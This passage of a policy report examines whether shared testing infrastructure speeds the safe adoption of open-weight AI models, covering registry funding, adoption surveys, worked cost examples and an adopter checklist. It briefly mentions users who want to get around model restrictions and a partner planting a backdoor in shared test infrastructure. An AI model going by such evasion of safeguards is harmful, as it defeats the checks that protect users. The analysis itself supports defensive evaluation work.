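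Vetted access would still have had drawbacks. Hugging Face would have had to send sensitive records to another company, which in this case was also the unwitting source of the attack. A small organisation might not think to apply until it was under attack. But many small organisations don't have the computers or staff to run a large open model.

Nobody has published a direct comparison of GLM-5.2 and a closed model with its safeguards relaxed. A useful one would give both models the same attack records and compare how long each took and what it missed. Until then, the safest preparation is to arrange access to both. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. It also said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

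### Who pays for maintenance

PyPI receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for open-source security work, funds two of the people who handle PyPI's security. Alpha-Omega's co-founder Michael Winser warned in early 2026 that many registries lack the money and staff to provide the security people now expect of them.

Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI made the largest recent grant, giving a total of $12.5 million for open-source security in March 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). At an assumed $150,000 per engineer, that would pay 83 people for a year, shared among all the registries and projects that need help. Nvidia's planned spending on open-weight models is about 2,000 times as large, though spread over five years. In October the software company Sentry promised another $1 million for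 maintainers, foundations and software it depends on (Linuxiac, *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers*, 2026).

Woollacott (2026) reported in *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* that downloads were rising by 30–50% a year and that people had found 1.8 million malicious packages so far in 2026. If downloads grow by 40% a year and donations stay the same, donations per download will halve in about two years. OpenSSF, the foundation that organised the funding pledge, expected AI-discovered flaws to increase the number of new package versions three- to fivefold.

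Some of the donors are adding to maintainers' work. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reported that AI coding tools give maintainers more code to review, while many projects have no reliable funding. It therefore seems fair for AI companies to pay for repairs as well as for finding flaws. Akrites' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, announced that several AI companies had joined banks, telecoms firms and software companies in a shared repair effort.

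Registries that rely on donations have the same free-rider problem as other open projects. GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others pledged in September to help fund registries, and in May the Rust Foundation (2026) joined a new working group on how to pay for them. One option is to charge the companies whose automated systems download the most, while keeping access free for everyone else. This would raise money from those who can best afford it and encourage them to store local copies instead of downloading the same package thousands of times.

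Those companies would then have to secure their local copies. Artifactory is software for managing such copies, and its release notes for one version in July credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws, according to Willison.

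## Judging whether shared infrastructure slows or speeds safe adoption

A firm that waits three days before installing a new software package loses a little time but may avoid malware. Shared infrastructure (the computers, data, tests, repositories and software that many organisations use and maintain together) involves many such trade-offs. To judge whether it helps overall, people need to measure how it affects safe adoption. Safe adoption means putting a model to use after checking its relevant risks and reducing them to an accepted level.

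### Four measures of safe adoption

Time to first checked use is the time between a model's release and a firm's first use of it after a check. The check must cover the exact version and the firm's intended use, and the person doing it must be able to reject the model. Mozilla reports that users approve AI agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time, so a record of approval doesn't prove that anyone reviewed what was approved.

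This calculation has to include firms that never check, because leaving them out makes a group look faster when some of its members skipped the work. Suppose five firms adopt a model. Three check it after two, four and six weeks, and the other two never do. The median for all five is six weeks, but it would fall to four if the two that never checked were left out.

The share of users who check at all is easier to survey. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. That includes 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so once. The survey covered AI tools in general and doesn't show how thorough the assessments were.

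Cost per user should include the shared work and each firm's own checks. It should also count money from governments and donors, because a test that is free to a firm may still be expensive to run.

Harm after adoption is the hardest to measure. A fair comparison would count incidents per thousand months of use and separate minor from serious ones. But a firm that records everything its model does will find more incidents than one that records nothing, so better checking can make a model look more harmful. Disasters are also too rare for a comparison of a few dozen firms to reveal much about them.

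### Why download counts don't measure safe adoption

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the site counts every request for certain files, usually a small settings file, as a download. Requests that ask only for information about the file also count, so the total can rise without anyone receiving the weights. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says the figures also count the same user repeatedly, as with software packages. Organisations on its top plan can buy more detailed logs that help identify separate users. A firm whose automated system fetches a model 200 times a day would add about 6,000 downloads a month, while a hospital group that downloads it once and copies it to 40 sites would add one.

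Measures of actual use have problems too. OpenRouter passes users' requests to many different models. In June 2026, its five busiest models by tokens processed were all open-weight, but closed providers led by number of requests (Shrivastava, 2026, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*). Open models were doing more of the long coding and agent tasks that use many tokens. Neither figure shows whether anyone checked the models before using them.

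### How sharing speeds adoption up and slows it down

The clearest saving comes from testing a model once and letting many firms reuse the result. A shared team can also hire specialists, such as virologists, whom a small firm couldn't afford. Firms often can't get this testing from the developer, since most of the 37 open-weight model families that RAND reviewed met none of its four testing approaches.

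Common formats save time when a firm does its own checks. If the shared test runs in a harness the firm already uses, its staff can change the instructions, add their own examples and run it again. Trusted results help with internal approval, because a security department that accepts an outside report doesn't have to start its review from scratch.

Partners in shared infrastructure have to agree on what to test, who pays and when to publish. Bucknall and colleagues cite ITER, an international project to develop fusion power in which rival countries pooled their resources. It is nine years behind schedule, and private start-ups are on track to overtake it. Pooling didn't prevent the delay, though it may not have caused it, since fusion is very difficult.

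Queues can cause longer delays than meetings. If a shared team takes eight weeks to test each model and a new model arrives every four weeks, about six models will be waiting after a year. The next model to arrive would wait about another year before the team started testing it.

A group may also settle on the lowest standard that every member accepts. A hospital needs to know whether a model invents drug doses, but a bank and a games company may not want to pay for that test. If every member has a veto, the shared set of tests will include only those that no member opposes.

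The most dangerous problem is that firms may put too much trust in a shared test result. The hosted version of a model may pass a safety test because of filters that a firm doesn't get when it downloads the model. The testing software could also be compromised. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure, which would give an attacker a route into every firm that used it.

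### Fifty firms and one test

Suppose fifty firms want to use the same new open-weight model. If each firm tests it separately and takes three weeks, the testing takes 150 team-weeks in total.

Suppose 50 firms would each need three weeks to test a model alone. If one team instead runs a shared test in eight weeks, and each firm then spends one week on local checks, the total work falls from 150 team-weeks to 58, or from 3 per firm to 1.16. But the firms can't start using the model until nine weeks have passed, six weeks later than if they had tested alone.

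When the next model comes out, the shared team already has its questions, software and graders. If reusing them cuts the shared test to two weeks, the delay disappears and firms can adopt the model after three weeks, as before. The total work is only 52 team-weeks.

The first shared test saved 92 team-weeks but deprived the firms of a combined 300 weeks of use. Sharing was therefore a net loss if a firm lost the equivalent of more than about 0.31 team-weeks for each week without the model. Over four models, the savings would grow to 386 team-weeks while the delay stayed at 300 weeks, so sharing would be a net gain unless each week of delay lost a firm the equivalent of more than about 1.3 team-weeks.

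Each row after the first changes one thing in the original example. Work is measured in team-weeks, and the wait is the number of weeks from release to first checked use.

| Situation | Work alone | Wait alone | Work shared | Wait shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shared test, 50 firms | 150 | 3 | 58 | 9 |
| The next test reuses the first | 150 | 3 | 52 | 3 |
| The next test also waits four weeks for a committee | 150 | 3 | 52, plus meetings | 7 |
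| Only three firms take part | 9 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| Every firm repeats the full test anyway | 150 | 3 | 158 | 11 |
| Only 32 firms would test if left alone | 96 | 3, but 18 firms never check | 58 | 9 |

Sharing takes as much work as not sharing when there are four firms, and more when there are fewer. It also takes more if local checks last longer than about 2.8 weeks, so sharing a result wastes effort if nobody trusts it.

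The last row uses the World Economic Forum's figure of 64%. If the shared test leads the other 18 firms to do a week of local checks, all 50 use the model safely, and sharing has sped up safe adoption even though it delayed adoption. But if 20 of the 32 careful firms skipped their local checks because the model had passed the shared test, and the other 18 still did none, only 12 firms would have checked the model for their own purposes.

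The speed of AI progress also matters. If a better model replaces this one after 12 weeks, firms that test alone get nine weeks of use from it, while those that wait for the first shared test get three. Some would reasonably skip the model altogether.

Sharing also changes how mistakes spread. Suppose any test has a 10% chance of missing a certain flaw. If 50 firms test independently, about five miss it, and the other 45 can warn them. With one shared test, the average number of firms whose test misses it is the same, but there is a 10% chance that all 50 are exposed at once, unless a local check finds the flaw. The real difference may be smaller, because an eight-week test should be better than a three-week one and separate firms often use the same public tests.

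### Why firms adopt or avoid open models

The best recent evidence on adopters is Mozilla's May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. The survey, run with the research company SlashData, found that open models were more popular than closed ones but less likely to reach live use. The figures in SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* imply that about 40% of all the developers surveyed ran open models live and 45% ran closed ones, so open models did not lead in live use.

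Developers mostly struggled with deploying, scaling and maintaining open models. The share of users running closed models live rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at companies with more than 1,000 employees, but for open models it rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData concluded that individual organisations can't solve the problem just by spending more, and that better hosting, tools and ways of handling updates would help more than better models.

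This is the strongest evidence that shared infrastructure could speed up adoption, but the pattern may have another explanation. Large companies may put open models through stricter security and legal reviews, which could cancel out the advantage of having more staff. If so, part of the gap comes from safety work, and closing it wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

Shrivastava also reported Mozilla's finding that AI projects reached live use 67% of the time with support from an established vendor and 33% of the time when organisations did everything themselves. But organisations that pay for support may have had better-funded projects to begin with.

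Few adopters seem to choose open models for safety. Among developers who chose them, 30% did so mainly for lower costs and 28% mainly for privacy. Respondents to the Linux Foundation's *The State of Open Source Software in 2025* (2025) gave similar reasons for choosing ordinary open-source software, including better productivity (86%) and less dependence on one supplier (84%). In a separate Linux Foundation survey about AI that countries or organisations can control themselves, 69% counted transparency and the ability to audit software among open source's top benefits. Being able to audit a model is useful, but many people who want that ability may never use it.

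Some users want fewer safeguards. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online community of people who run and adapt open models on their own machines. Its members valued privacy, reliability and the chance to experiment, but they also wanted to get around restrictions they saw as censorship. Fragmented, hard-to-learn software held them back. Better shared tools would help these users adopt models faster without making their use any safer.

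### Speed and stability in software delivery

Software engineers have long argued about whether releasing changes faster means breaking more things. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has studied this for more than a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and measured speed and stability together:

- **Throughput** covers how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a team releases changes, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release.
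- **Instability** covers the share of releases that need immediate repair, and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. It sorted teams into seven groups. The two best groups, about 40% of the sample, did well on both speed and stability, while another 10% of teams did badly on both.

These results show that speed and stability can go together, but not that a particular team can speed up without losing stability. Skilled drivers may be faster and safer than beginners, but any of them will crash more often if they drive faster. DORA's own findings on AI fit this pattern. Greater use of AI went with higher throughput but also more instability, and 30% of respondents had little or no trust in the code AI wrote.

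Those findings are self-reported. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA as explaining that, of two otherwise similar people, the one who uses AI more "will report" more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster.

CircleCI, which sells software for building and testing code, based *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) on its customers' records instead of a survey. The report found that the fastest teams made most of the gains from AI, while the bottom half saw little or no improvement. Changes broke more often and took longer to fix, though a small minority of teams produced more changes and stayed stable.

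By August 2026, stability had improved, but most teams still weren't delivering faster. Confident Commit (2026) described in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* how developers were starting more work than they could review and combine. CircleCI's data has a similar weakness to download counts. Bowley pointed out in *More code, less delivery* that it records how often automated tests and builds run, not how often teams release anything.

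The DORA report found that organisations with better internal platforms, the sets of tools that a company's programmers share, got more value from AI. Its foreword describes a pilot at Adidas. Teams that could work independently and get quick feedback became 20% to 30% more productive, while teams tied closely to the company's central planning software gained little or nothing.

Both kinds of Adidas team probably used shared systems, but some teams had to wait for them. One company's account is weak evidence, but it suggests that a shared AI test will be more useful as software firms can run themselves than as a service they have to wait for.

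The first rounds may also be slow. DORA's May 2026 report on the returns from AI describes productivity dipping for one to three months before output rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). A group that abandons a shared test after one slow round could miss most of the benefit.

### Why the software evidence may not apply to open models

A software team can usually undo a bad release, and DORA counts quick recovery as part of good performance. A firm that adopts a bad model can also stop using it, although it can't take back leaked data. But a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. DORA's findings are therefore more useful to a firm deciding whether to adopt a model than to a developer deciding whether to publish one.

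Software teams can also reduce risk by releasing many small changes, each of which can do only limited damage. A new model replaces all of the old one's weights at once. An adopter can still give the new model to a few users first, but a developer can't test a release by publishing only some of the weights.

DORA's measures of instability cover failures that a team notices and has to repair. If a stranger uses a downloaded model for fraud, the model's developer and the firms that adopted it may not notice. Repairs are also less certain. A good patch can remove a software flaw completely, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, it is unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will be.

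### How strong the evidence is

Studies of shared security work in ordinary software could help, but some measure effort rather than results. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) interviewed staff at nine companies about which protective tasks they did. The companies took security unusually seriously, and one researcher conducted and scored all the interviews. The study can show what careful firms do, but not whether those tasks reduce supply-chain attacks.

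This table grades each source on how well it answers the question about safe adoption of AI models, not on its overall quality.

| Evidence | What it supports | Grade | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlashData and Mozilla | Missing tools and upkeep slow the use of open models | Moderate | It covers the right models but doesn't measure safety |
| World Economic Forum | About a third of organisations don't check AI tools first | Moderate | It asks directly about checks but not about their quality |
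| DORA | Good shared tools can go with both speed and stability | Weak to moderate | It is large and detailed but covers software that teams can repair |
| CircleCI | Checking becomes the bottleneck when other work speeds up | Weak to moderate | It uses real records but doesn't count releases |
| *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* | Some firms carry out shared security practices | Weak | It has nine firms and no data on harm |

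None of these studies compares firms that reuse a shared AI test with similar firms that test alone. A consortium could run such a study by giving a randomly chosen half of its members the shared results immediately and the other half the results three months later. It could then compare how soon each group adopted the model, how many firms checked it, what the checks cost and what went wrong afterwards. Fifty firms would probably be enough to detect a difference of several weeks in adoption time, but far too few to detect a change in rare, serious harm.

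The evidence so far suggests that shared tools can probably speed up the adoption of open models, and that shared tests can save work when many firms reuse them. Whether these tools and tests reduce harm is still largely unknown.

### A checklist for adopters

A firm can't repeat every test, and repeating some would waste its time. It should concentrate on the ways its own use differs from the shared test.

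| Shared result | Rely on it if | Check locally |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for weapons or hacking skills | Qualified outsiders tested a version without refusals | Whether the firm's tools or extra training add new abilities |
| General ability scores | One tester ran all the models in the same way, on questions unlikely to be in their training data | A few dozen examples of the firm's own work |
| Refusals and filters | The tests used the downloadable weights | The complete system, including the firm's own filters |
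| Malware scans and signatures | The file's fingerprint matches the one tested | The fingerprint, after every download |
| Performance in other languages | The test included the languages of the firm's users | Real requests in those languages, with a fluent reviewer |
| Privacy and access to other systems | Never, since every firm's set-up is different | Which data, accounts and tools the model can reach |

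A model's test score can depend on the software around it. Shrivastava described a coding test on which an outside harness, the program that lets a model use tools and take actions, beat an AI laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points. A shared score from one set-up may therefore be a poor guide to another. Tse and colleagues note that open weights make it easier to adapt models to less common languages, regional needs and specialised work. A general shared test is least likely to cover these uses.

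Before starting its local checks, a firm should write down which results would make it reject the model. It should repeat the checks after fine-tuning the model, changing its tools or installing a new version. If it finds a problem, it should tell the people who run the shared test so other firms don't have to discover it themselves.

A firm should wait for shared test results if a failure could seriously hurt people and the firm can't test for that failure itself. It should also wait if the only available tests cover a different version of the model. It has less reason to wait if the job is low-risk, a person reviews the output and the firm can easily switch back. In that case, it can start with a few users while the shared test continues. Waiting can also be more dangerous than adopting the model, for instance when a firm needs it to investigate an ongoing attack.

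For cases in between, a rough calculation can help. Suppose a model would save a firm $5,000 a week, so waiting six weeks for a shared test costs $30,000. If the test would cut the chance of a $2 million data leak from 3% to 1%, it would reduce the expected loss by $40,000, and the firm should wait. If the leak would cost only $1 million, the reduction would be $20,000, and the firm should do its own checks and go ahead. The cost of a leak has to include losses to customers or patients as well as the firm's own.
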